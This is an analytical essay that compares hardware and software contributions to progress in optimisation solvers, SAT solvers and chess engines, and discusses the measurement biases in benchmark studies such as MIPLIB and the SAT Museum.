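The factor of 50 leaves out the instances on which the new solvers had the biggest advantage. On 149 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark instances (62 percent), none of the old solvers finished within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers' geometric mean time on these 149 was 104 seconds. They finished 123 in under ten minutes and all but two in under an hour. All three new solvers finished 105 of the 149, so the result did not depend on one exceptional solver.

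Koch and colleagues decline to report a speedup for these instances because the figure would depend as much on the time limit as on the solvers. A day is 830 times as long as 104 seconds, which suggests that software sped up these instances at least 830-fold, but waiting a week for the old solvers could have given a much larger number. For the same reason, they don't combine the two groups of instances into one score. They find a 50-fold speedup on the instances that both old and new solvers finish, and have no speedup factor for the majority of modern test problems.

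The second result has its own selection problem. According to Koch and colleagues, an instance could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set only if at least one solver of the time could finish it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules excluded problems that modern solvers cannot handle and problems that had become very easy. A set chosen in 2001 by the same rules would have contained far more problems that the old solvers could finish. Even with better hardware and software, five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when the team did its study.

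According to Koch and colleagues, no solver can typically finish an integer program at first, and the step from unsolved to solved is almost always due to a better algorithm. Hardware and software then both reduce the solving time until the instance becomes easy, after which any further speedup comes mostly from hardware. If that is right, the share of the speedup attributed to software depends on the age of the instances tested. It would be smaller for problems that were already easy in 2001 than for problems that people have only just learned to solve.

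The search trees fit this account. The old solvers finished two of the 339 integer programs at the root node, without branching. The new solvers finished 25 that way, an increase that a faster processor alone can't produce.

In linear programming, by contrast, the old solvers could solve every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Memory was the more serious limit, since old 32-bit programs cannot use more than about four gigabytes. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no available solver could handle. CPLEX first solved it in 2009, after 139 days. About ten years later, a machine with far more memory and 88 cores took 16.5 hours. This speedup of roughly 200 times combines hardware and software gains, and nobody has measured how much of it came from the solver.

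### Earlier studies of CPLEX

Several earlier studies compared versions of CPLEX on integer programs. Koch and colleagues summarise the totals, and the table adds annual rates and their own result.

| Study | Years covered | Integer programs | Mean speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodi (2010) | 1991–2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Bixby and others (2004) | 1997–2002 | 758 | about 12 | 64% |
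| Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) | 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | 17% |
| Koch and colleagues | about 2001–2020 | 105 | about 50 | 22% |

The late 1990s stand out as unusually fast, but the three later rows aren't good evidence that progress then slowed smoothly, because the studies use different instances and treat unfinished runs differently. Lodi's figure is almost certainly too low. In a run with a limit of 30,000 seconds, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15 percent of 1,852 models, or about 278, while version 11.0 solved 67.1 percent on the same hardware. Most of the 1,734 speedups in the average must therefore come from models that the old version never finished, where the true speedup is larger than the recorded one. Achterberg and Wunderling's figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the old version hit the time limit on 732 of 2,928 models and the new one on 87.

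Even so, Lodi's factor of 67.9 is far below Grötschel's estimate of about 30,000 for almost the same period. Unfinished runs may explain part of the gap. A factor of 30,000 is about 15 doublings and a factor of 68 is about six, so the estimate of software's share in this period depends heavily on which figure one accepts.

In all of these studies, the gains were larger on harder models. Bixby's team found an average speedup of 528 on models that had taken the 1997 version more than 27 hours, compared with 12 overall. Achterberg and Wunderling found speedups of up to 78.6 on models that had been difficult for the 2002 version. Part of this is selection, since researchers who choose models because the old version did badly on them are bound to find improvement. But Koch and colleagues also found, twenty years on, that the largest gains were on problems the old solvers could not finish.

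### Past SAT winners on one machine

SAT progress appears faster in the time leap challenge than the 5 to 15 percent a year that Grace found in competitions. The challenge's two machines differ in clock speed by a factor of about 5.6. The ratio was similar in Koch and colleagues' hardware test, where the new machine ran CPLEX about 20 times faster. If the hardware gain for SAT was also around 20, then software had to match it in 13 to 16 years, which requires 21 to 26 percent a year. This estimate is rough, because nobody timed unchanged SAT code on both machines as Koch and colleagues did with CPLEX, but it is still hard to reconcile with 5 percent a year.

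Biere and colleagues have the longest record of solver progress on fixed hardware. Their SAT Museum collects past SAT competition winners and a few other historically important solvers, patched to compile and run correctly today. In *The SAT Museum*, they ran 24 of these solvers, dating from 1992 to 2022, on identical 2016 processors with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. They wanted to answer a claim by two prominent researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades.

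The table shows how many instances some of the solvers finished in four of the competition sets, using the fuller counts that Biere and colleagues presented later in 2023.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 | 141 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 80 | 235 | 245 | 203 |
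| Kissat, 2022 winner | 80 | 249 | 281 | 232 |
| CaDiCaL, 2023 winner | 79 | 235 | 272 | 285 |

On every set, solvers improved a great deal between 1997 and 2008 and kept improving afterwards. The later gains are much larger on recent problems. Between MiniSat in 2008 and the winner of 2022, the number of problems solved rose from 67 to 80 on the oldest set and from 190 to 281 on the 2022 set. Looking only at the 2002 problems, one could reasonably conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Biere and colleagues ran nothing on old hardware, so these counts can't be used to calculate the shares of progress due to hardware and software, but they do rule out better machines as the only reason recent solvers look better.

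Biere and colleagues also found that solvers improved slowly in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify the formula before searching. Grace found smoother progress, but her SAT data cover only five years, which might contain just one jump or none.

The four people behind the Museum all organise or enter the SAT competitions, and they acknowledge that this gives them an interest in showing that the competitions produce progress. They also point out that developers test on the problems of past competitions, which gives newer solvers an advantage on older sets. For instance, the 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers had probably used the 2021 problems to improve it. This advantage can't explain the whole trend, because the developers of the 2021 winner had not seen the 2022 problems, and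 it still solved 284 of them, compared with MiniSat's 190.

The apparent jump in 2023 may owe as much to a change in the problems as to a better solver. That year's winner solved 285 of the new problems, 53 more than the 2022 winner, but did slightly worse than the 2022 winner on all three older sets in the table. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 problems, more than the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Teams that enter the competition also submit problems to it, and Biere and colleagues ask whether several teams had submitted problems that suited their own new techniques.

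## Chess engines on old and new machines

The chess experiments are rougher than those on SAT and integer programming. Hobbyists ran most of them, imitating an old computer by giving a modern engine less time or fewer positions to examine. The results are in Elo points, and converting them into speedups requires knowing how many points a doubling of speed adds, which depends a lot on how fast the engine already is.

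### What a doubling of speed is worth

Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, measured this in the late 1970s by having copies of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths, with 20 games per pairing. The copy searching three plies ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5.5 against the five-ply copy. By the Elo formula, these are rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points, though with so few games either could easily be off by 100.

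In a second experiment, Thompson played searches of every depth from four to nine plies against each other. His rule of thumb was a gain of 250 rating points per extra ply, or 100 per doubling of speed. The two figures agree if an extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, which is about 2.5 doublings. The rule only worked for the shallower searches. Grace gives a lower figure for Belle, about 200 points per ply between 1,400 and 2,000 Elo, with smaller gains above that.

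A later test of the engine Houdini 3 covered a much wider range. It started at 2,000 positions per move and doubled that number eleven times. At each step, the faster copy played a match against the slower one. The table shows every other step.

| Positions per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
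| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

Houdini gained 1,920 Elo points over all eleven doublings, but the last doubling added only about a quarter as many points as the first. The rule that every doubling adds the same amount of Elo is therefore a fair approximation only over a few doublings.

Stockfish, an open-source engine that has been at or near the top for over a decade, shows diminishing gains from extra thinking time even sooner. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around one million positions per move, compared with about four million for Houdini. At the longest times tested, Stockfish was only 14 points better with 90 seconds than with 45. The 100 games in that match were too few to distinguish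 14 points from zero, but the downward trend in gains is clear.

Chess programmers have tried to extend the curve to tournament games. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, one participant used rating lists to estimate the gain for the engine Komodo. Going from 3 to 6 seconds a move was worth about 90 points, and going from 30 to 60 seconds about 70. Kai, another participant, fitted the formula

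gain per doubling = 107 × t^(−0.20),

where t is the number of seconds per move on one modern core. At 180 seconds, the average for 40 moves in two hours, this gives about 38 points. Each doubling of t multiplies the next gain by 2^(−0.20), or 0.87. The gains therefore form a geometric series, and even unlimited time would add only 107/(1 − 0.87), or about 820 points, to Komodo's strength at one second a move. Kai labelled this last step speculation.

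Part of the decline comes from draws, which become more common as both copies get stronger and leave the faster one fewer chances to win. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion of a 3,000-game test of Komodo 9.3, one participant called this a flaw in the Elo model, since an engine clearly finds better moves in an hour than in a second. Laskos and duncan discussed an extrapolation in which doubling Komodo's time adds nothing at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, because every game Komodo plays against itself is then a draw.

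### A modern engine at the speed of a 1990s computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played on the computers of the 1990s. To simulate slower machines, Hippke reduced the number of positions Stockfish could examine and assumed a fixed thinking time. Published benchmarks linked the number of positions to MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and then to the year in which a computer reached that speed. Stockfish played 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, which calibrated the ratings.

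On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997, it reached about 3,000. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. On these figures, a desktop computer with better software could have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

For the 2021 version, Hippke matched positions per second directly to years, using processors that cost less than $1,000 new. In the benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and about 71 million on an AMD 5950X from 2021. Deep Blue examined about 32,000 times as many positions a second as Stockfish on the 1995 Pentium.

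Hippke estimated an error of perhaps 20 percent in the computing figures and up to two years in the dates. The 20 percent estimate looks too low. In another set of benchmarks, Stockfish 9 ran at about 5,600 positions a second on a 150 MHz Pentium, which is slower than the figure for the 75 MHz chip. Positions per MIPS in those benchmarks also differ by a factor of about two between the old Pentium and a modern AMD processor, so matching machines by MIPS is only approximate. Still, a twofold error in computing power would change the rating by only roughly 70 points in this range.

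Stockfish also had an unrealistic gigabyte of memory, useful mostly for its hash table, which stores positions it has already searched. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that cutting Stockfish 15.1's table from 64 MB to 1 MB lost 48 Elo points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 MB to 1 MB lost 95 in four-minute games. The loss depends on how full the table gets, and a slow machine fills it slowly, so Stockfish would probably have lost less on a 486.

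The comparison with Kasparov is harder to defend, because it equates a rating from a list of engines with one from human tournaments. But the Stockfish team similarly estimated that Stockfish 11, on a modern four-core processor, could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. Hippke's figures imply a factor of about 1,500 between a modern machine and the 486. Neither estimate comes from games against a champion.

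In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* (Petersen, Kock and Lejeune, 2021), Petersen tested Stockfish 13 against old chess programs, slowing it to about 300 positions a second on an emulated 45 MHz processor of a type common in old chess computers. Stockfish beat the Mephisto Amsterdam, a dedicated chess computer from the 1980s, by 25 games to nil. Against the stronger Mephisto Genius, it won 52 games, lost 3 and drew 4. Kock warned that the emulator probably did not reproduce the old processor's timing accurately. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a neural network trained on modern machines, so Petersen's result reflects both better ideas and computing power for development that nobody had in the 1980s.

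### An old engine on a modern computer

Christiano had also asked how an old engine would do on modern hardware. Hippke tried to find out in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Rebel 6, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to the modern standard for communicating with testing software. Fritz, a leading program of 1997, was the obvious choice, but versions before 2001 cannot communicate with modern testing software.

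Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,544, a gap of 1,129 points. A faster machine should have narrowed this gap, but the amount can't be measured because Rebel scored no points. Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games at the original gap, and estimated that collecting ten draws would take a 16-core machine about a day. He was on holiday without such a machine, so he asked for volunteers. Slowing Stockfish down until Rebel could compete would have been easy, but it would have repeated the earlier experiment.

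By the Elo formula, a gap of 1,129 points should produce a draw about every 330 games, not every 2,200. If the formula holds for a gap this large, 1,000 straight losses suggest that the faster machine did little to narrow the gap. That assumption is doubtful, since small errors in the formula matter a great deal when one side almost never scores.

A very rough split between hardware and software is still possible. Stockfish 8 was about 400 points stronger on 2019 hardware than on 1997 hardware. On the old hardware it was about 585 points ahead of Rebel, but it ran on a Pentium II with more than three times the clock speed of Rebel's Pentium. If the faster processor accounts for 150 of those points, about 435 came from software, which is close to an even split. The figures come from different lists and machines, so an error of 100 points either way would not be surprising.

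### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke had more success comparing two versions of the same engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The hardware comparison used a good but affordable processor from each year. The Intel i7-4770K of 2013 ran Stockfish at 10 million positions a second, and the AMD 5950X ran it at 78 million, about eight times as fast. Both processors used all their cores, and much of the gain comes from the newer chip having more of them.

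Hippke then varied the thinking time of the two versions until they were evenly matched. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, with a stated range of 30 to 35. The 32-fold software gain equals five doublings and the 8-fold hardware gain equals three, so software accounts for five of the eight doublings, or about 63 percent.

Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress. Eight times as much computing raised Stockfish 3 by 189 Elo points. The two Stockfish versions differed by 379 points on CCRL, a rating list that compares many engines, and by 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because Stockfish plays only against itself. Dividing 189 by these gaps gives 50 percent and 30 percent.

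Both gaps in this calculation come from comparisons on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software. The total should also include the 189 points from hardware, which makes hardware's share 189/568, or 33 percent, on the CCRL figure and 189/820, or 23 percent, on the other. Hippke had added the hardware and software gains in an earlier comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and arrived at about 70 percent for software.

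Even the corrected Elo shares do not fit the match results well. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points from each of three doublings. At that rate, the five doublings it needed to match the other version would add 315 points, which is less than the gap between the two versions on either list, and later doublings should add less than earlier ones. The two versions were probably closer in strength in Hippke's fast games than on either list. Counting doublings avoids this problem because it does not use the lists.

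The fast games are a weakness, because Hippke tested none longer than 30 seconds and assumed that the result would also hold for longer games, inviting others to check. Each set also had only about 100 games. If half the games in a set are draws, the standard error is about 25 points, or 0.4 of a doubling at 63 points per doubling. The range of 30 to 35 is therefore too narrow unless it combines many sets.

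### Longer games and newer versions

Later tests of newer versions count against that assumption. *Useful data* reports matches of nearly 72,000 games each between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long. This second factor is an extrapolation, since Stockfish 14 never had more than eight times as long and was still 46 points behind.

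With equal time, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by about 165 Elo points in both the short and the long games. Quadrupling Stockfish 14's time gained it about 124 points in the short games but only 76 in the long ones. The lead was therefore equivalent to 2.6 doublings of computing in the short games and four in the long ones. The new software replaces more hardware when there is more computing to begin with, which is the kind of interaction Christiano wanted to measure.

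If affordable processors kept improving at the rate of Hippke's two chips, hardware added about 1.2 doublings between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17. Software's share would then be 68 percent at the short time control and 77 percent at the long one. The Stockfish team used the lower factor when it announced version 17, telling users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

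A tournament among older versions of Stockfish on fixed hardware also shows large software gains. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 15 was 555 to 661 points stronger than Stockfish 7 in very fast games, depending on the set of opening positions. The largest gain came with Stockfish 12, the first release to use a neural network for evaluation. It was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11 with one set of openings and 217 points stronger with another.

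Endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, matter much less. Tables for up to six pieces added about 16 points to Stockfish 11 and 3 to Stockfish 15.

Recent Stockfish releases have improved at a steady pace. The developers report gains over the previous version of up to 50 Elo for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19. Stockfish 19, the newest version, dates from 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). These gains are the best results from matches between successive versions, so their sum of 186 points is an upper estimate. But all of the gain comes from software, at ratings where extra computing would add nothing according to the Komodo extrapolation. Stockfish 14 already had a rating of 3,745 on the CCRL blitz list in 2021.

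### Four decades of ratings

Over longer periods, the main evidence comes from rating lists, which combine the effects of hardware and software. Grace found that the best chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose at about that rate from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the same list to 2018 and finds that ratings rose almost linearly, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress.

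Rating lists mix gains from hardware and software, as the Swedish list's jump in 2008 shows. That year the Swedish testers moved to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Around the same time, the much stronger Rybka 3 took over the top of the list. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped then without any change of hardware, so Rybka must have accounted for part of the rise.

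Grace also used CCRL to confirm that software had improved. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware. But almost all the progress on the lists from 2006 to 2013 came in one jump, so this comparison is a poor guide to the longer trend.

Hardware's share of the 50 Elo points gained each year depends on how fast computing power grew and how many points each doubling added. Computing power grew 38 percent a year according to Thompson and colleagues, which is 0.46 doublings. At 60 points per doubling, the Deep Blue team's planning figure and what Grace calls "forum folklore", hardware supplied about 28 of the 50 points, close to Grace's estimate of half. It supplied 46 points at Ken Thompson's figure of 100 per doubling, but only about 18 at the roughly 40 that Kai extrapolated for tournament games. Ken Thompson's figure comes from weak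 programs and Kai's from strong ones, so if computing power grew at a steady rate while ratings rose linearly, hardware's share of the yearly gain probably shrank over the decades and software's grew.

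## Why the measured shares differ

In the fixed-hardware comparisons, software's share of the doublings ranges from 42 percent for linear programs to 77 percent for Stockfish in longer games. Part of this spread is real, since the programs and periods differ. But the share also depends on what experimenters choose to measure and how they average it, and these choices can change it by 20 points or more for the same runs.

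### Dividing the interaction

The 2020 version of the time leap challenge by Fichte and colleagues clearly shows an interaction between hardware and software, although its counts include some wrong answers. The table gives the average share of instances that each group of solvers finished.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

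New software alone adds 20.5 percentage points, and new hardware alone adds 13.7. Together they add 69.2, so 35.0 of those points appear only when the new software runs on the new hardware.

If the software had improved first and the hardware second, software would get credit for 20.5 points and hardware for the remaining 48.7. In the opposite order, hardware would get 13.7 and software 55.5. Software's share of the gain is therefore 30 percent or 80 percent, depending on the order. Grace's method attributes the interaction to software, which corresponds to the 80 percent figure. The chess regression by Thompson and colleagues attributes the interaction to computing power, so it more closely resembles the calculation that gives 30 percent.

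A common compromise is to average over the two orders. Software then gets 38.0 points, the average of 20.5 and 55.5, and hardware gets 31.2, so software's share of the 69.2-point total is 55 percent. With only two factors, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally between them. Game theorists call this rule the Shapley value and use it to divide the profits of a joint venture.

The rule treats both factors alike, but it is still a convention. No experiment could show that half of the 35 points belongs to software, because those points appear only when the new solvers run on the new machine. The size of the interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Counts of solved instances can show an interaction even when the hardware and software speedups multiply.

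In the corrected 2021 version, software's share is 35 percent if it is counted first and 66 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 51 percent.

### The level of play to reach

Christiano later gave an example in which the answer depends on how strong the program has to be. He estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. That is 5.6 doublings from software and at least 10 from hardware, so software's share is at most 36 percent. He used Stockfish 8 as the modern engine because it has no neural network, which kept the computation used for training out of the comparison.

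Christiano thought software looked far more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015 instead, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computing. Software therefore gets a larger share of the credit when the target is harder.

One reply to Christiano offered a toy model of this. Let the rating be log(log C) + t, where C is computing power and t is time in suitable units. If computing power grows exponentially, so that log C = t, the rating rises at a rate of

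1/t + 1,

where the first term comes from hardware and the second from software. At t = 0.5 hardware contributes twice as much as software, and at t = 4 only a quarter as much. The model leaves out all the constants, so it can't say in which year the two were equal. It does show how software can come to dominate without improving any faster, just because each doubling of computing power adds less than the one before.

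### Runs that hit the time limit

When a solver runs out of time, the result is what statisticians call censored: the experimenter knows only that the solver needed longer than the limit. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, explain why every simple way of handling these runs causes a bias. Comparing only the instances that both solvers finish favours the weaker solver. They imagine a solver for problems with no objective that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is allowed. It would solve very few instances, but no other solver could beat it on those. Counting an unfinished run as if it had ended at the limit also favours the weaker solver. In a comparison across twenty years the weaker solver is normally the old one, so both methods understate the progress in software.

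A penalty can push the result the other way. In *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown define the penalised average runtime (PAR) as the mean running time when each unfinished run counts as a × κ, where κ is the time limit and a is a penalty of at least 1. With an infinite penalty, the solver that finishes more instances always ranks higher, and running time only breaks ties.

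For example, suppose two solvers both take 10 seconds on one instance and 50 on another. On a third, the new solver takes 100 seconds and the old one hits a limit of one hour. The new solver's average is 53 seconds. The old solver's average is 1,220 seconds with no penalty, 12,020 with a = 10 (PAR10) and 120,020 with a = 100 (PAR100). The new solver looks 23, 225 or 2,250 times better, although they were equally fast on the two instances that both finished.

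Koch and colleagues calculated how this would affect their own comparison of old and new integer programming solvers on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set.

| Time limit | No penalty | PAR10 | PAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

With Koch and colleagues' hardware factor of 20, software accounts for 55 percent of the doublings if its factor is 37, 66 percent if it is 335 and 75 percent if it is 8,125. They present these numbers as a warning and point out that a ratio of penalised times is not really a speedup.

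Published figures differ by even more. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that better algorithms made CPLEX 55,000 times faster between versions 1.2 and 12.2, on an internal set of 1,852 models. Lodi's factor of 67.9, for versions 1.2 to 11.0, very likely comes from the same set. A few more releases can hardly explain an 800-fold difference, so most of it probably comes from how each study treated unfinished runs and averaged the rest.

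Counting solved instances avoids penalties, but it can make hardware look almost useless. On a set of 59 integer programs from 1998, an academic solver called SIP solved 41 on a 167 MHz machine. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that it solved only five more on a machine about 30 times faster. Nearly all the instances were either easy for SIP or far too hard for it. New hardware added many more solved instances in the time leap challenge, probably because its test set contained more problems of intermediate difficulty.

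### Choosing and tuning to the test problems

Researchers often test a new method on problems that were difficult for the old one, which can make a useless change look like an improvement. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes an experiment by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci that shows this. They picked 38 instances on which CPLEX had needed more than 10,000 nodes and 100 seconds. They then tested nine versions of an added constraint that was always true and so could not itself help. With eight of the nine, CPLEX became 8 to 25 percent faster on average. The constraint had only changed the order in which CPLEX read the variables, but the 38 instances included many on which CPLEX had been slow by chance, so almost any change was likely to make it faster.

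The same effect can reverse a conclusion. Lodi and Tramontani switched off zero-half cuts, a family of cutting planes, in CPLEX 12.5. This made CPLEX 23 percent slower on models that took 1,000 seconds or more either with or without the cuts. When they instead chose the models that took that long with the cuts on, switching them off seemed to make CPLEX 18 percent faster.

Choosing instances because they were difficult for the old solver exaggerates software progress. Koch and colleagues point out that discarding easy instances also raises the measured speedup, but that another bias lowers it. People write models that current solvers can handle, so the collections contain too few problems that only a future solver could solve.

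Tuning to well-known test sets favours new software, because developers of older software could not tune to problems that had not yet been published. The effect can be very large when the problems in a set are similar. With its default settings, the SAT solver Spear had a PAR10 score of 466 seconds on a set of software verification problems. Hutter and colleagues report that settings chosen for those problems cut the score to 1.37 seconds, a factor of about 340, without a new algorithm. The gain is usually smaller on a mixed set, but it can still change the ranking. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), a report on a product that chooses settings automatically, claims that the product enabled CPLEX 12.9 to solve 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems, more than any other solver in the comparison.

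Koch, Martin and Pfetsch think the progress visible in MIPLIB is "probably overstated" for this reason. Nobody has measured by how much. The best test would use problems collected after the newest solver's release.

### Luck in the search tree

The order of the variables matters because solvers constantly choose among options that look equally good. A solver may give two variables the same score and branch on whichever it read first. A different choice near the root can lead to a completely different search tree. The same version of CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling problem without branching on a Linux machine, but needed 1,426 nodes on one running IBM's AIX. Researchers call this performance variability.

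*MIPLIB 2010* reports solving 100 reorderings of each of 67 instances with SCIP, an academic solver. The slowest order took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the most stable instance and 915 times as long on the least stable one. Picking the fastest order for every instance would have made the whole set 1.77 times faster than the original order, and picking the slowest would have made it 3.82 times slower.

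Over a large test set, most of this luck averages out. Lodi and Tramontani ran CPLEX 12.5 with two random seeds, which affect only how it breaks ties. The average difference was under 1 percent over about 3,100 models, but 8 percent on the 236 hardest. Such differences are negligible next to a 50-fold gain over twenty years, but they matter much more for a claim that a single release is 5 percent faster, or for a striking example like Grötschel's production-planning model.

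Luck can still favour one side when an experiment keeps only the best run. In one benchmark, choosing the fastest of five extra seeds for each instance cut CPLEX's average time from 50.6 seconds to 29.9. Koch and colleagues' virtual best solvers similarly use the best run for each integer program, selected from six runs for the new group (three solvers, each on one core and on up to eight) but only two for the old group. This gives new software an advantage, though some of the difference between the runs reflects real strengths. But the old solvers were about twice as variable as the new ones on a single core, so choosing the best from a given number of runs helped them more.

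Developers can also mistake luck for progress if they keep testing with the same random seeds. FICO, which makes the solver Xpress, changes its seeds and reorderings after each release (FICO 2018).

### Ratings from self-play

Chess also has a test-set problem, because an engine's rating depends on its opponents. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 Elo points in self-play but only 379 on the CCRL list. By the Elo formula, Stockfish 13 should score about 97% and 90%, respectively.

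Self-play probably shows a larger software gain because two versions of one engine share most of their knowledge, so the stronger one can exploit a small advantage repeatedly. Unrelated engines have different strengths and weaknesses, which makes the results less one-sided. Hippke calculates software's share as 70 percent from the self-play figure and 50 percent from the CCRL figure. Including the hardware gain in the total raises these shares to 77 and 67 percent.

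Self-play probably exaggerates the value of hardware as well as software. Most measurements of the gain from doubling speed, including those for Houdini and Komodo, come from an engine playing a faster copy of itself. The bias is worst when a study takes one gain from self-play and the other from a rating list with many engines.

### What counts as faster hardware

Old programs can't use everything that a new machine offers. A higher clock speed and faster memory help them immediately. Koch and colleagues note that new processor instructions help only after developers at least recompile the code, and that extra cores usually require them to redesign the algorithm. Old 32-bit programs gain nothing from 64-bit processing. But when Fichte and colleagues recompiled some old SAT solvers as 64-bit programs, the solvers often crashed or solved fewer instances.

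Timing an old program on a new machine leaves out part of what the hardware can do, which raises software's measured share. Timing a new program on an old machine raises hardware's share instead, because the program's developers wrote it for larger caches and more memory.

The largest item in dispute is whether to credit the speedup from extra cores to hardware or software. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch estimate that, between SIP on the 167 MHz machine and Gurobi on a modern PC, the computer contributed a factor of 30, the software at least 17.5 and running on several cores about 3. Software's share of the doublings is 39 percent if the last factor is credited to hardware, and 54 percent if it is credited to software because someone had to write the parallel code.

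The same question arises with GAMS's solver comparison *Expanding the Focus* (2026). In September it added a new version of the open-source solver HiGHS, whose parallel search makes better use of the test machine's 24 cores, so the gain depends on both the cores and the new code.

Software's share in Hippke's Stockfish match is 63 percent when the hardware gain is measured for whole processors costing less than $1,000, which became eight times as fast. The older chip has four cores and the newer one sixteen, so each core became only about twice as fast. Counted per core, software's share would be about 84 percent. The two chips may also have differed in price, since $1,000 is only an upper limit. If the newer chip cost twice as much as the older one, computing per dollar grew only fourfold and software's share would be 71 percent. The per-dollar figure is more useful to someone with a fixed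 budget, and the per-core figure to someone running a program that can't use several cores.

### What a better experiment would report

A better experiment would run old and new programs on both old and new machines and publish all the running times, so that readers could calculate the hardware and software shares whichever improvement is counted first. It would repeat the comparison at several time limits or levels of play. It would also separate the speedup on instances that both old and new programs finish from the number of instances that only the new programs finish, as Koch and colleagues do.

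The test set should include problems that no developer has seen, chosen without regard to which solvers they are hard for. Each program should run with several seeds or orderings, and someone should check its answers. *MIPLIB 2010* also recommends confidence intervals, which show how easily luck could have produced a difference. For hardware, experimenters should report the gain per core, per machine and per dollar, and whether anything else was running.

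Much of this depends on people keeping old code. SIP's source code survived, and Tobias Achterberg, a solver developer at IBM, compiled it for a modern computer along with the 1990s version of CPLEX it relies on. On 56 of the 59 instances, SIP produced search trees of exactly the same size as in 1998.

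## How clause learning changed SAT solving

Clause learning in SAT solvers is probably the best example, among the four kinds of program, of an insight that required few resources. Small groups developed it in the 1990s on ordinary workstations, and most competitive solvers for practical problems have used it since.

### Search without learning

A SAT solver reads its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a group of literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable such as x1 or its negation, ¬x1. To satisfy the formula, the solver has to make at least one literal true in every clause.

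The search in the guest-list example follows DPLL, a method that Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed in the early 1960s. DPLL makes its forced deductions by a rule called unit propagation. If every literal in a clause but one is false, the last one has to be true. Setting that literal may leave other clauses with only one open literal, so the solver repeats the rule until it can deduce nothing more. It then guesses a value for an unassigned variable, which is called a decision, and propagates again.

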